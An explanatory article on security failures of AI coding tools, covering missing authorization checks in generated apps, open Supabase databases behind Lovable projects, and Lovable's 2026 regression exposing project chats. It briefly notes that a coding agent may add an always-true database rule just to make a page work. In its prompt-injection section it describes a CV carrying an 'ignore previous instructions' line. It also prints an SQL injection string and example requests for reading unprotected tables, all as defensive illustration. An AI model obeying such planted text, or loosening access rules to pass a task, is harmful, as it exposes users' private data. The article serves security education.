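# Security failures of AI coding tools: missing authorization checks and exposed system prompts

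## Authorization checks, system prompts and how AI coding tools use them

An AI coding tool uses a language model to write program code from instructions in ordinary language. Some of these tools now produce whole applications, with a database, user accounts and a public web address, and many of their users have little programming experience. Two kinds of security failure recur in reports about these tools. In one, the application runs, but its server gives a user's records to any other user who requests them, because nothing in the code checks who is allowed to see them. In the other, the tool's system prompt, the hidden instructions its language model receives before it answers, becomes public.

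### Assistants, agents and app builders

The most limited kind of AI coding tool is the assistant inside a code editor. GitHub Copilot began this way, proposing the next line or function for the programmer to accept, change or discard. The programmer remains responsible for designing the application, deciding where the suggested code goes, and reviewing the code. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) calls this AI-assisted programming.

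A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, reads a project's files, edits them, runs commands and uses the results to try again. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle in Codex. The harness, the software around the model, sends the model a prompt. The model replies with either a final message or a request to use a tool, for example to run a shell command. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. A single user request can lead to hundreds of these tool calls.

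How many of those steps a person approves depends on the settings. Claude Code has three kinds of permission rule. An "allow" rule lets a tool run without approval, an "ask" rule requires confirmation first, and a "deny" rule blocks the tool. Course slides from UT Austin reduce any such system to two questions, what the agent can touch and when it must ask. Neither question concerns the content of the code, so an agent with permission to edit a file can choose, without human involvement, which addresses on the server require a login and which conditions go into a database query.

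App builders such as Lovable do even more of the work. The user describes an application in plain language, and the service designs, writes and hosts it. The user may never open the code. Lovable reported more than eight million users and over 100,000 new applications a day in early 2026, according to Deng and colleagues.

Vibe coding means building software by describing it to an AI and accepting the code with little or no review. Many people do this with agents as well as with app builders designed for it, and Deng and colleagues cover both Lovable, an app builder, and Claude Code, an agent. They are concerned more with the decisions about architecture and trust that the AI makes without human review than with badly written lines of code. Someone who asks for "an app where customers can see their invoices" has described a feature without saying whether customers can also see each other's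 invoices. Vibe coding usually leaves that decision to the model.

### Authentication and authorization

Authentication establishes who a user is, typically through a password, and authorization determines whether that user may do what they are requesting. OWASP's *Authorization Cheat Sheet*, a guide from a non-profit that publishes widely used advice on web security, stresses that a user can have either one without the other. A customer with a valid password has no right to most of what the system could show them, while an anonymous visitor may still view the login page. Programmers often write "auth" for both terms, but MITRE's *CWE-862* discourages this in favour of "AuthN" for authentication and "AuthZ" for authorization.

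Duarte, Oke and colleagues (2026), in *ABSENTIA*, write the authorization policy of an application as a relation:

permitted(u, r)

Here u is a user and r is a resource, such as an invoice or a message. The relation is true when u may act on r and false otherwise. A fuller version would include the action, since permission to read a document does not always include permission to delete it. An authorization check is code, or a database rule, that refuses a request unless the relation is true for it. A login check only identifies u, so it cannot determine whether u may act on r.

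Authorization is awkward because every application has its own relation. In a billing service, permitted(u, r) might hold only when u owns the account that r belongs to. In a shared workspace, it might hold for everyone on the team. In MITRE's example of medical records, only the patient and the patient's doctor should have access to a record. Roles such as "user" and "administrator" are not enough to decide such cases, since two patients have the same role but must not read each other's records. Security engineers call this the horizontal side of authorization, and use "vertical" for the side that concerns ordinary users reaching functions meant for administrators.

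### An invoice route with and without the check

A web server consists largely of routes, each of which pairs an address with the function that runs when a request for that address arrives. The route below, adapted from an example by Duarte and colleagues, returns an invoice to a logged-in user. It is written in Python with the Flask web framework.

```python
@app.get("/api/invoices/<int:invoice_id>")
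@login_required
def get_invoice(invoice_id):
    invoice = Invoice.query.filter(
        Invoice.id == invoice_id
    ).first_or_404()
    return jsonify(invoice.to_dict())
```

The line `@login_required` rejects anyone without a valid session. The query then looks up the invoice by the number in the web address, which the user controls. If Alice owns invoice 41, Bob can log in to his own account, request `/api/invoices/41` and receive her invoice. By counting up from 1, he can download every invoice in the system.

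The repair is one more condition in the query:

```python
    invoice = Invoice.query.filter(
        Invoice.id == invoice_id,
        Invoice.account_id == current_user.id
    ).first_or_404()
```

The database now looks for an invoice numbered 41 that belongs to the person making the request. No such row exists for Bob, so he receives a "not found" error.

An ordinary functional test passes on both versions:

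```python
def test_user_can_read_invoice(client):
    log_in(client, "alice")
    reply = client.get("/api/invoices/41")
    assert reply.status_code == 200
```

The test follows from the feature: a user should be able to open an invoice. Alice logs in, opens her own and gets it, with or without the ownership condition. To tell the two versions apart, a test needs a second account and must expect a refusal:

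```python
def test_user_cannot_read_others_invoice(client):
    log_in(client, "bob")
    reply = client.get("/api/invoices/41")
    assert reply.status_code == 404
```

Developers write this test only if they have already thought of a user like Bob. Clicking through the finished application is also unlikely to reveal the missing check. MITRE's *CWE-639* gives an example in which a page lists only the current user's invoices, so it looks correct in normal use, but an attacker can bypass the page and send the server a different invoice number. Hidden buttons, filtered lists and anything else that runs in the browser are conveniences for honest users, and OWASP tells developers never to let them decide access. In the same guide, OWASP warns against using long random identifiers in place of a check. They are harder to guess, but a user who obtains someone else's identifier, perhaps from a forwarded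 link, can still get the record.

MITRE also notes that authorization flaws can appear when a single-user application becomes multi-user. Vibe-coded projects usually develop in much the same way. The builder tries the prototype with only one account, for which permitted(u, r) is true for every record in the database.

### Why SQL injection is easier to see

SQL injection, the classic flaw of web applications, makes a useful comparison. SQL is the language in which programs query databases, and an injection occurs when text from a user changes the query itself. Duarte and colleagues set a search route with this flaw beside the invoice route, behind the same login check. A version of its central line, this time with an ownership condition, might read:

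```python
db.execute(f"SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE account_id = "
           f"{current_user.id} AND memo LIKE '%{q}%'")
```

The variable `q` holds whatever the user typed into the search box. A user who types `' OR 1=1 --` closes the quotation early and adds a condition that is always true, and the database returns everybody's invoices. The cure is a parameterized query, which sends the command and the user's text to the database separately:

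```python
db.execute("SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE account_id = ? "
           "AND memo LIKE ?", [current_user.id, f"%{q}%"])
```

The database engine can no longer read the text as part of the command, whatever it contains.

Anyone who knows the pattern can find the injection in the code, where text from the request passes through a variable into a command. Duarte and colleagues describe this defect as a flow, and a flow from user input into a database command is dangerous in any application. The defect in the invoice route is a missing relation between the user and the invoice. The route's query handles user input safely and would pass any inspection for injection. The same code would be correct in an application where all staff share all invoices.

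A missing check is also hard to find. Before calling the invoice route broken, a reviewer has to make sure that nothing elsewhere in the application already limits callers to their own invoices. That limit could come from a function that runs before every route, or from Row Level Security, a set of database rules that decide which rows each user may read or write. Static analyzers, which search source code for known patterns of error, mostly fail to detect missing checks, in large part because confirming that a check is missing requires examining the whole application.

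### The names of the flaw

Security reports use several overlapping labels for authorization failures. The broadest, broken access control, covers every case where an authorization check is missing or enforces the wrong rule. The narrower labels come mostly from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a numbered catalogue of software flaws that the American research organisation MITRE maintains.

CWE-862, "Missing Authorization", applies when software performs no authorization check before it acts. CWE-639, "Authorization Bypass Through User-Controlled Key", applies when a user can reach somebody else's record by changing the identifier in the request. The invoice route is a clear example of CWE-639. In practice, the two categories overlap. One of MITRE's examples for CWE-862 is a bulletin board that verifies the user's password and then displays any private message whose number the user supplies,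 which is the same flaw as in the invoice route.

The same attack has two other common names. Older texts call it an insecure direct object reference (IDOR). OWASP's list of risks for APIs, the interfaces through which programs send each other requests, calls it broken object level authorization (BOLA). *API 01:2023 — Broken object level authorization* treats the names as synonyms, but MITRE suspects that IDOR is one part of a wider BOLA category. The difference rarely matters in cases involving AI coding tools, where the attacker typically just swaps one record's identifier for another.

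The flaw catalogued as CWE-639 predates AI coding tools. Its entry dates from 2008, and it still turns up in established services. Duarte and colleagues report that in November 2025, broken access control in OpenReview, which many machine-learning conferences use for peer review, exposed the identities of authors and reviewers for more than 10,000 submissions. People who obtained the data harassed reviewers and offered them bribes. The organisers restored the review scores from before the breach but could not make the reviewers anonymous again.

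### What a model receives before it answers

The model behind a coding agent receives much more text than the user types. Bolin explains that in Codex, the prompt starts with a system message from OpenAI's server, followed by descriptions of the tools the model may call and instructions that ship with the Codex program. It then describes the sandbox, which limits the files and network connections that shell commands can reach, and includes any standing instructions from the user or the project. The prompt ends with a note on the current folder, followed by the user's request. The term "system prompt" usually means the part of this text that the tool's maker wrote, which most users never see.

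Anthropic's *Explore the context window* gives representative sizes, in tokens, for a Claude Code session. A token is a word or piece of a word.

| Text in the model's context | Tokens |
|---|---|
| System prompt | 4,200 |
| The model's notes from earlier sessions | 680 |
| Information about the computer and folder | 280 |
| Names of connected external tools | 120 |
| Short descriptions of optional skills | 450 |
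| The user's general preferences | 320 |
| The project's instruction file, CLAUDE.md | 1,800 |
| The user's request | 45 |

By these figures, the context holds 7,850 tokens before the user types anything, and the user's request makes up about 0.6 percent of the total. That share shrinks as the agent works, because whatever the model reads or a command prints is added to the context. In the same example, reading one source file adds 2,400 tokens, while the user's screen shows only a one-line notice that the agent read it. The harness sends all the accumulated text again with each new query.

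Software converts all of this text into one sequence of tokens, which are integers that index into the model's vocabulary, and the model generates further tokens from that sequence. Codex attaches a role to each item, and Bolin lists the roles in descending order of priority: system, developer, user, assistant. A role affects how much weight the model gives a passage, but it doesn't separate the passage from the rest of the text, as a parameterized query separates a search term from the command. The model therefore always has access to the system prompt and can write it out as well as follow it.

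### Prompt injection

The shared format also makes prompt injection possible, in which a model follows text in a file, web page or tool result as if it were a legitimate instruction. The term dates from 2022. In a 2025 article, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, says its resemblance to "SQL injection" misleads people. He gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. A candidate hides a line in a CV that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The model may follow that line as a command, although the recruiter meant the CV as data. This is an indirect prompt injection because the attacker never touches the system directly. Such text can reach a coding agent in many ways, since most of the agent's work is reading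 files and command output.

SQL has a boundary between commands and data, and parameterized queries enforce it. David C argues that a language model has no such boundary and only predicts the next token. Developers can mark outside text as data and train models to give it less authority, and both make attacks harder. He doubts that such measures will ever prevent these attacks the way parameterized queries prevent SQL injection. He advises assuming that an attacker can sometimes steer the model, and limiting the damage with safeguards that do not depend on a language model.

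### Asking a model and enforcing a rule

The makers of coding agents make the same distinction between instructions and enforcement in their manuals. A team can write in CLAUDE.md that the agent must never delete files in a certain folder, but Anthropic describes such a file as "context, not enforced configuration". To block an action whatever the model decides, Anthropic recommends a hook, a small program that runs before the tool does. Permission rules work on the same principle. Anthropic explains that instructions influence what the model attempts, but Claude Code, the ordinary software around the model, determines which attempts go through.

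In a web application, the server and its database play the role of that outer software. An instruction such as "make sure users can see only their own invoices" makes a coding agent more likely to write the ownership condition, but the agent may still omit it from some routes or put it only in the browser code. Once the line `Invoice.account_id == current_user.id` is in the server's query, it runs on every request to that route, without a model that a cleverly worded message could manipulate. The server will also enforce a wrong condition, so someone still has to verify that the condition matches the intended permitted(u, r).

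## Lovable applications with open databases, 2025 and 2026

The invoice route ran on a server between the browser and the database, and that server could reject requests. Many applications built with Lovable have no such server. The visitor's browser queries the database directly, so only rules inside the database can stop it from returning records the visitor should not see. In *Statement on CVE-2025-48757*, Matt Palmer, who worked for Lovable's competitor Replit, reports finding these rules missing or inadequate in about one in ten of the Lovable applications tested in March 2025. A much larger study in autumn 2026 found that the problem persisted.

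### From the browser to the database

Lovable usually connects the applications it generates to Supabase, a company that hosts Postgres databases. Supabase gives every database a web interface, so a program can read or change a table by sending a request to an address that contains the table's name.

1. Alice opens the shop's website, and her browser downloads the page's code. The code includes the address of the shop's database and a key, known as the anon key because it also works for anonymous visitors.
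2. Alice logs in. Supabase checks her password and sends her browser a signed token that contains her user ID.
3. The browser asks the database for Alice's orders and sends the key and the token along.
4. Postgres decides which rows to return, and the page displays them.

With short names in place of the real IDs and keys, the request for Alice's orders looks like this:

```
GET /rest/v1/orders?select=id,item&user_id=eq.alice
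apikey: PUBLIC_KEY
Authorization: Bearer ALICE_TOKEN
```

Every visitor's browser receives the same public key. According to *Aikido*, Supabase's page about a security scanner, the company expects browsers to use this key, and doing so safely depends on correct Row Level Security (RLS).

The condition `user_id=eq.alice` limits the answer to Alice's orders. It is part of the browser's request, however, and anyone can write a different request. The developer tools in an ordinary browser show the original, so a stranger can copy the address and the key, leave out the token and ask for everything:

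```
GET /rest/v1/orders?select=*
apikey: PUBLIC_KEY
```

The asterisk selects all columns, and without the condition on `user_id` the request covers all rows. None of the shop's own code checks the request before it reaches Postgres, so only Postgres can block it.

### An orders table in three states

Suppose the shop has three orders:

| id | user_id | item | address |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | alice | Desk lamp | 12 Mill Lane |
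| 2 | bob | Kettle | 3 Harbour Street |
| 3 | alice | Bookshelf | 12 Mill Lane |

With **RLS off**, Postgres applies no row rules. If the table is open to the web interface, as new Supabase tables were by default until late 2026, the stranger receives all three orders with their addresses. Alice sees only her own two on the shop's page because the page requests only those.

**RLS on, with a rule that is always true.** The shop's owner, or the model working for the owner, turns RLS on:

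```sql
ALTER TABLE orders ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
```

With RLS on and no rules, Postgres returns no rows to anyone who uses the public key. The orders are now safe, but Alice's order page is empty. The quickest way to get it working again is to add a rule, which Postgres calls a policy, that lets everything through:

```sql
CREATE POLICY "Read orders" ON orders
FOR SELECT USING (true);
```

Postgres evaluates the expression after `USING` for each row and returns the rows for which it is true. Here the expression is true for every row, no matter who sends the query, so Alice's page works again, but the stranger also receives all three orders again.

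**RLS on, with a rule that matches the owner.** The rule below follows an example for a to-do list that Palmer, in *CVE-2025-48757*, a technical advisory, recommends:

```sql
DROP POLICY "Read orders" ON orders;

CREATE POLICY "Read own orders" ON orders
FOR SELECT TO authenticated
USING ((SELECT auth.uid()) = user_id);
```

The function `auth.uid()` reads the user ID from the login token. Supabase signs the token, so Bob cannot edit his to name Alice. When Bob asks for every order, he gets only his kettle order. The stranger has no token and gets nothing. This rule is the shop's version of permitted(u, r), and it applies however the request is worded. The first line of the example is also necessary because Postgres returns a row if any applicable policy allows it, so adding the owner rule without removing the old one would change nothing.

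| State of the table | A stranger reads | Bob reads | Does RLS exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLS off | 3 orders | 3 orders | No |
| RLS on, always true | 3 orders | 3 orders | Yes |
| RLS on, owner rule | 0 orders | 1 order | Yes |

A scanner that checks only whether a policy exists, the question in the last column, passes the always-true rule along with the owner rule. According to Palmer, the security scan that Lovable introduced in April 2025 worked this way and didn't check whether the policy fitted the application. Pluto Security's *CVE-2025–48757* warns against assuming that a database is safe because it has RLS, but its query for finding open tables lists only those with no policy at all, so the query would also miss `USING (true)`.

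A better scanner would read the rule and flag `USING (true)` on a table called `orders`. But as with the invoice route, whether the rule is an error depends on the application, since the same rule is correct for a restaurant's menu.

Even with the owner rule, RLS cannot show visitors a seller's username while hiding the phone number in the same row, because it works on whole rows. Palmer suggests moving private columns into a separate table with its own rules, or using Postgres's column permissions. Writing to a table needs separate rules. If the shop lets customers create orders under their own ID, and the table has a `payment_status` column, Bob may be able to create an order already marked "paid".

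### The 2025 discovery

Palmer found the problem on 20 March 2025 in Linkable, a Lovable-built site that turned LinkedIn profiles into personal websites. Changing one request returned the site's whole table of users, including about 500 email addresses. Palmer posted the finding on X. According to Palmer, Lovable denied there was an issue, then deleted its posts and the site, and later brought the site back with a $2 fee.

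Palmer and a colleague, Kody Low, then looked for the same flaw elsewhere. The database behind Lovable's showcase of customer projects also lacked RLS, so they could obtain the full list. Their script opened the homepage of each of 1,645 projects, recorded the requests the page made to outside services, and repeated each request with the query changed to ask for all the data. By 21 March it had found 303 inadequately protected endpoints (the addresses that answer such requests) in 170 projects, or 10.3 percent of the total.

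The endpoints included tables of users, transactions and subscriptions. Others were functions that returned the developer's keys for paid services such as Google Maps and Gemini. The script never logged in or went beyond the homepage, so it would have missed tables that only the inner pages use. The sample was a showcase, so its 10.3 percent figure is not an estimate for all Lovable projects.

Palmer emailed Lovable on 21 March, and Lovable confirmed receipt three days later but did not answer further. On 14 April an engineer at Palantir, a data-analysis company, independently found the flaw and posted about extracting home addresses, API keys and personal debt amounts. Palmer then formally notified Lovable that publication would follow in 45 days. Lovable released its security scan ten days after the notice.

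On 24 May, Palmer went back to Linkable, by then a paid site maintained by a Lovable employee. RLS appeared to work for logged-in users, but removing the login token from a request made the database treat the sender as an anonymous visitor. Anonymous visitors could read everything and also write to the database. Palmer bypassed the site's payment system by adding a record with its payment status set to "paid".

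Palmer published the findings on 29 May, and they entered the CVE list, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, as CVE-2025-48757. GCVE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), a copy of the official entry with added data, gives a severity of 9.3 out of 10, which is critical. The score is high because the attack is simple and requires neither an account nor any action by a victim. It applies to the flaw in general, though an open table of film reviews is less serious than an open table of debts.

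The CVE entry covers Lovable versions up to 15 April 2025, but updating Lovable would not by itself repair the rules in a database that an older version had set up. Palmer listed no fixed version and told owners to review their own tables.

The entry is also labelled "disputed". According to GCVE's copy, Lovable objected that each customer "accepts a responsibility over protecting the data of their application". In that objection, Lovable disputed who was to blame without denying that strangers could read the tables. Palmer's employer had a commercial interest in the story, but it is hard to dismiss the finding for that reason because the Palantir engineer discovered the problem independently.

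### The Crissy Field study

On 2 November 2026, the German security firm Crissy Field and the business newspaper Handelsblatt published a study roughly 100 times as large as Palmer's. *Lovable AI Data Leak* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that the researchers took their projects from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, between December 2025 and September 2026. They selected the projects that used Supabase and recorded what each database returned to a visitor who had not logged in. They then made read-only requests with the key that each site gives to every browser.

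| Group | Number |
|---|---|
| Lovable projects in the sample | 159,041 |
| Projects using Supabase | 34,545 |
| Projects whose database returned records without a login | 24,664 |
| Sites with readable email addresses | 7,403 |

The 24,664 projects make up 71 percent of the Supabase projects, but an application can be among them and still be secure. A shop has to show its products to people without accounts, and a restaurant has to show its menu. In Lovable's usual design, that information comes straight from the database.

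Readable email addresses are a stronger sign of trouble, and the researchers found them in 10,560 tables. Some of these may also be public on purpose, such as the contact address of a business or a blogger, so the 7,403 sites are only possible leaks. The researchers also ran a classifier over the data with a confidence threshold of 85 percent, and it marked about 4,000 sites as exposing sensitive information. That is probably closer to the number of serious cases, though classifiers make errors too.

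The sample is also not representative. Common Crawl holds only pages that its crawler could find, which leaves out many private prototypes and abandoned experiments. Lovable reports more than 50 million projects, so the study covered about 0.3 percent of them. The study also left out the database feature that Lovable introduced in late 2025. Ganglani calls the result a floor, which is surely right for the number of exposed applications, but the percentages could be higher or lower across Lovable as a whole.

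Individual cases leave less room for doubt. Cybernews' *Apps built on Lovable AI expose passport details and 200,000 chat messages* lists several:

- One service provider's database returned more than 1,000 passport records, with nationalities and expiry dates.
- Event organisers and restaurants exposed tens of thousands of orders and tickets, including postal addresses, payment information and the ticket codes.
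- A property management company left open AI-written summaries of its internal emails about tenants and owners.
- A lifestyle forum exposed 80,000 user profiles and more than 200,000 chat messages. The messages in many of the headlines about the study came from this one site.

Nobody needs to ask whether a passport register was meant to be public.

Lovable replied that this was a known, industry-wide problem with how people configure Supabase. The study did not involve a break-in at Lovable. Techzine's *Lovable under fire over data breach* reported a separate flaw, in Lovable's own platform, that exposed project data.

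### Supabase databases beyond Lovable

Six weeks earlier, the security company UpGuard had published evidence supporting the "industry-wide" part of Lovable's reply. It examined about 300,000 web domains that appeared to use Supabase, regardless of the tool used to build them, and found 16,326 databases with tables that anyone could read. Abbi Labs' *Security monitoring for AI-built apps* puts the number containing personal data at 9,104.

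UpGuard's researchers collected domains from a service that identifies website technology and from Google's data on Chrome users, then tried to read a table named "users" on each, according to Clubic's *Plus de 16 000 bases de données Supabase exposent des données personnelles*. One of the databases they could read belonged to an African consulate in France. Infobae's *Hallan 16 mil bases de datos de Supabase que exponen contraseñas, direcciones* (2026) reports that it held the records of 25,000 people, including the emergency housing where each of them lived. A valet parking service in the United States exposed the records of more than 100,000 customers, including their number plates, their tipping history and the staff's notes about them.

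UpGuard's 16,326 databases amount to about 5 percent of the domains, against 71 percent in the Crissy Field study of Lovable applications. The two rates are not directly comparable, because Crissy Field counted every project that returned any record, while UpGuard looked for a table of users. Smaller studies that Infobae mentions also vary widely. One found personal information exposed at 28 percent of 107 start-ups from the Y Combinator programme, and another found readable tables in 39 of 1,072 AI-assisted applications, or under 4 percent. Although all of these studies found the flaw, none gives a rate that applies to AI-built software in general.

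It is also uncertain how much of this is the work of AI. Clubic quotes UpGuard's researchers as saying that the sites' common feature is that coding agents created them. Origo's *Több mint 16 ezer adatbázis maradt nyitva* (2026) reports more cautiously that the study does not show AI built all 16,326. The cautious claim is better supported, because looking at an open table from outside does not reveal who or what created it, and people made this mistake by hand for years. Google's Firebase also encourages applications to connect directly to their data store. In *18th March 2024*, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) described a scan that had found about 124 million unprotected records in 900 Firebase applications, including 20 million passwords.

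However, there is a specific reason to suspect coding agents. Supabase turns RLS on automatically for tables created by hand in its visual editor, but Clubic points out that it does not do so for tables created by a program, which is how agents such as Claude Code and Codex create them. Someone who leaves the job to an agent may not know that the setting exists. UpGuard also found databases where RLS was on but the rules were badly written, either always true or similarly flawed.

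The founder of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, said publicly that AI had written all of its code. In *Hacking Moltbook*, the security company Wiz says its researchers browsed the site on 31 January 2026 and within minutes found the Supabase key in the page's code. The key was harmless in itself, but the tables had no row-level security (RLS), so anyone could read about 35,000 email addresses, 1.5 million tokens that gave control of the agents' accounts, and private messages in which some agents had shared keys for other services.

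Wiz traces the exposure to a single configuration setting, but closing it took four rounds of fixes because row-level security (RLS) applies to each table separately. Moltbook's maintainers first secured the tables of agents and owners, then the private messages. Strangers could still edit any post on the site. This was more serious than usual because thousands of AI agents were reading the posts and might have followed a prompt injection hidden in one. After the maintainers blocked the editing, Wiz found another exposed table with 29,631 email addresses. The last fix came a little over three hours after Wiz's first message.

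### Who is responsible for the rule

Lovable's position has some merit. Whether an order is private depends on the shop, which the owner knows better than Lovable or Supabase does. The owner also chose to collect the customers' addresses. If Lovable locked every table, it would hide the menus and product lists that visitors are supposed to see.

The owner has to know that there is a database policy to get right. Lovable says that 80 percent of its builders have non-technical backgrounds, according to Backlist's *Lovable says it crossed $500M ARR*. Around the time of the Crissy Field study, its chief executive, Anton Osika, told CNBC that AI was collapsing the barriers to starting a business, as Cybernews reports. Knowing what a database policy is was one of those barriers. As with the invoice route, testing with a single account would not reveal the mistake. Semafor's *the hottest new vibe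 coding startup lovable is a sitting duck* said in 2025 that inexperienced users might not know which questions to ask. A contract can make such users liable for a leak even if they don't know enough to notice it.

Lovable's own record also counts against leaving security to customers, because a restaurant owner was unlikely to catch flaws that Lovable itself did not. Linkable was still open two months after Palmer's first report, while a Lovable employee was maintaining it. The showcase database was also open. Rankiteo's *Supabase and Lovable* describes an application for setting exams and managing grades that exposed more than 18,000 users. The entrepreneur Taimur Khan found 16 flaws in it, six of them critical, while Lovable was featuring it on its Discover page.

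Lovable is in a much better position to check for open databases. Palmer's script tested 1,645 projects from the outside in about a day. Lovable could send the same kind of request to every application before publishing it, and it knows the names of all the tables. It would still have to ask the owner about any readable tables, but owners need no technical knowledge to answer a question like "Should strangers be able to see your customers' orders?"

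Supabase is also partly responsible. Its head of information security, Bil Harmer, responded to UpGuard's findings by calling its projects "secure by default" and saying that the company shares responsibility for security with its customers, Infobae reports. The first claim was hard to reconcile with the fact that tables created by a program started without RLS. Supabase has since changed a different default. As of 30 October 2026, new tables are closed to its web interface until someone opens them, according to Abbi Labs. This is an improvement because an application won't work if its developer forgets that step, and somebody will notice. An agent trying to get the page working can still open the table and add `USING (true)`. Tables that existed before the change keep their old access.

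Defaults matter so much because warnings to individual owners do not work well. Willison notes that after the Firebase scan in 2024, only 24 percent of the site owners the researchers contacted fixed the problem. Defaults matter for whole applications as well as for tables. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that the security firm Red Access found about 5,000 publicly accessible assets that were made with Lovable and similar tools and contained sensitive corporate data. Some of the tools had made applications public unless the user changed a setting.

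A sensible division of responsibility would have the owner decide who may see each kind of record. The app builder would ask the owner, write a rule that matches the answer, and test the rule with a stranger's request and a second account. Owners would then be at fault for making customers' orders public if they had chosen to do so, but not if nobody had asked them.

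## Missing checks in the platforms themselves: Lovable, Base44 and Grok Build

Even if an owner writes every database rule correctly, the application's security still depends on the company that hosts it. App builders' own servers store customers' source code, conversations with the model and sharing settings, so they need authorization checks too. At Lovable, a change to the server software in February 2026 undid a restriction from the year before. Base44's registration service never checked whether an application accepted new users. Grok's app builder had an access setting, but at least one paid account defaulted to the most open option.

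Neither Lovable nor Wiz, which investigated Base44, says whether AI wrote the faulty server code. The two cases are therefore evidence about companies that sell AI coding tools, but may not be evidence about the code those tools write.

### How Lovable reopened its public projects

A Lovable project has two separate access settings, according to Lovable's *Our response to the April 2026 incident* (2026). One controls who can visit the finished website, and the other controls who can open the project in Lovable's editor, which shows the source code and the whole conversation with the model. A bakery, for example, can keep its project private while its website is public.

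When Lovable launched, anyone could read a "public" project's code and chat, and could "remix" the project, which means copying it to start a new one. Lovable wanted newcomers to learn from each other's prompts. Free accounts could create only public projects. Many users thought "public" just meant that people could visit their website, and Lovable gradually withdrew public access to projects' code and chat.

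| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Lovable stops its API from returning the code and chats of public projects |
| May 2025 | Enterprise customers can no longer create public projects |
| November 2025 | New projects start as private on every plan |
| 3 February 2026 | A server change makes the code and chats of public projects readable again |
| 22 February 2026 | A researcher reports this for the first time |
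| 3 March 2026 | A report arrives from the researcher who later goes public |
| 20 April 2026 | The researcher posts about the flaw on X, and Lovable repairs it |

The February change was a regression, meaning that it broke something that used to work. It happened while Lovable was "unifying permissions" on its servers, according to a company statement quoted by The Stack. Lovable has not published the code, but one possible cause is that a programmer or a model merging several sets of rules lost the March 2025 restriction, which was an exception to an older rule that everyone could read public projects. Lovable says only that someone should have caught the mistake. A test with a second account, like the one for the invoice route, would have failed as soon as the change went in.

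### The reports that HackerOne closed

Several researchers reported the readable projects through HackerOne, which runs programmes for outside researchers to report vulnerabilities to companies. Its staff sort the reports (triage) and pass on the valid ones. HackerOne closed all of these reports without alerting Lovable's security team, because Lovable's guidance still described readable chats in public projects as intended.

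As with the invoice route, whether this was a flaw depended on who was supposed to have access. Lovable had changed who should have access in 2025 without updating the guidance, so the behavior each researcher reported was still listed there as intended. Lovable now says it will update the guidance whenever a product change affects access to user data.

@weezerOSINT, the researcher who filed the 3 March report, says the programme marked it as triaged and closed a later report as a duplicate. Lovable's security team had read neither report. After 48 days, @weezerOSINT posted the findings on X. Some accounts confuse this researcher with Matt Palmer, who published the 2025 findings on open databases (CVE-2025-48757).

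*Lovable denies mass data breach* (Dharampal-Hornby, 2026) reports that Lovable first replied, "We did not suffer a data breach", but admitted that its documentation of what "public" meant was unclear. Later that day, the company blamed HackerOne's handling of the reports, then conceded that pointing to documentation was not enough. Two days later, in a longer account, it called its first response dismissive and accepted responsibility for the outdated guidance. Lovable had learned of the problem 57 days after the first report and then fixed it in less than two hours.

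Lovable also cited a SOC 2 Type II report, an independent audit of whether a company's security controls work as described over a period of months. In this case, the triagers had followed incorrect instructions.

### What a free account could read

@weezerOSINT claimed that anyone with a free account could read other customers' source code, database credentials, chat histories and customer data. The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days* says this took as few as five API requests. One project belonged to Connected Women in AI, a Danish non-profit. Its source code contained credentials for a Supabase database, and the exposed records included names, job titles, LinkedIn profiles and customer numbers from the payment service Stripe.

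Lovable's account is narrower. The company says that outsiders with a project link could read the code and chats of public projects, but that private projects and Lovable Cloud, its hosting service, were never affected.

These accounts are mostly compatible. Lovable described the data its own servers exposed, while @weezerOSINT also counted the data a reader could reach with it. Anyone who finds a database password in source code can use it to open the database, whoever hosts it. How much Lovable's flaw contributed in the Danish case depends on the type of credential, which The Next Web does not specify. If the code held only Supabase's public key, the database's Row Level Security must also have been inadequate. If it held the secret key, which bypasses Row Level Security, the readable code would have been enough to expose the data.

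Lovable's reassurance about private projects is weaker than it sounds, because free-plan users originally could not make projects private. Requiring a link also gave little protection, since Lovable used to display public projects on their owners' profile pages.

Lovable changed its position on source code. It first defended the visibility of public projects as intentional. It later said that it had closed access to code as well as chats in March 2025, and that the regression had reopened both. The later account is more believable because it is more detailed and makes the company look worse.

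It is unclear whether Lovable added ownership checks only for new projects. @weezerOSINT requested two projects by the same developer, using the same account and the same API address. The server returned "403 Forbidden" for a project created in April 2026, but returned the full source code of an older one, which the developer had edited ten days earlier. The researcher concluded that Lovable had added ownership checks for new projects and left the old ones open, and The Next Web reports this as fact. But new projects had been private by default since November 2025, so the server would have refused a stranger's request for the April project even if Lovable had fixed nothing. Distinguishing the two explanations would require testing a new project that its owner had deliberately made public. Under either explanation, older public projects were still exposed.

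### Why chat histories are worth stealing

An exposed system prompt contains text by the tool's maker, but a chat history contains the customer's own information. Users of an app builder have good reasons to put sensitive material there. The model needs to know what the application stores, so they describe their business and its data. Its replies can include the commands that create the tables, with the name of every column. When something breaks, they paste in the error message, and a message about a failed database connection can look like this invented one:

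```
could not connect to
postgresql://admin:S3cret@db.example.com:5432/shop
```

That line gives away a username, a password, the server's address and the name of the database. Someone adding payments to a shop may also paste the payment service's secret key into the chat when prompted for it, because the chat box is the obvious place to enter it. @weezerOSINT described finding error logs, business logic and shared credentials, as well as names, email addresses and dates of birth in one project's history.

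An attacker can use the database layout even without a password. Palmer's 2025 script could find only the tables that a site's homepage requested. Someone who reads the chat may learn the names of all the other tables, and perhaps that the owner turned off a security rule to get a page working.

A key removed from the source code still appears in the conversation. If a stranger may have read it, the owner has to revoke it with the service that issued it and create a new one. Lovable made nearly all public projects private after the disclosure, but this did not remove any copies people had already made. On 22 April the company was still working out which projects other users had opened.

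### Base44's open registration

Base44 is an app builder that the website company Wix bought in 2025. Businesses used it for internal chatbots, knowledge bases and personnel systems. In July 2025, Wiz found a way into applications that their owners had restricted to invited colleagues.

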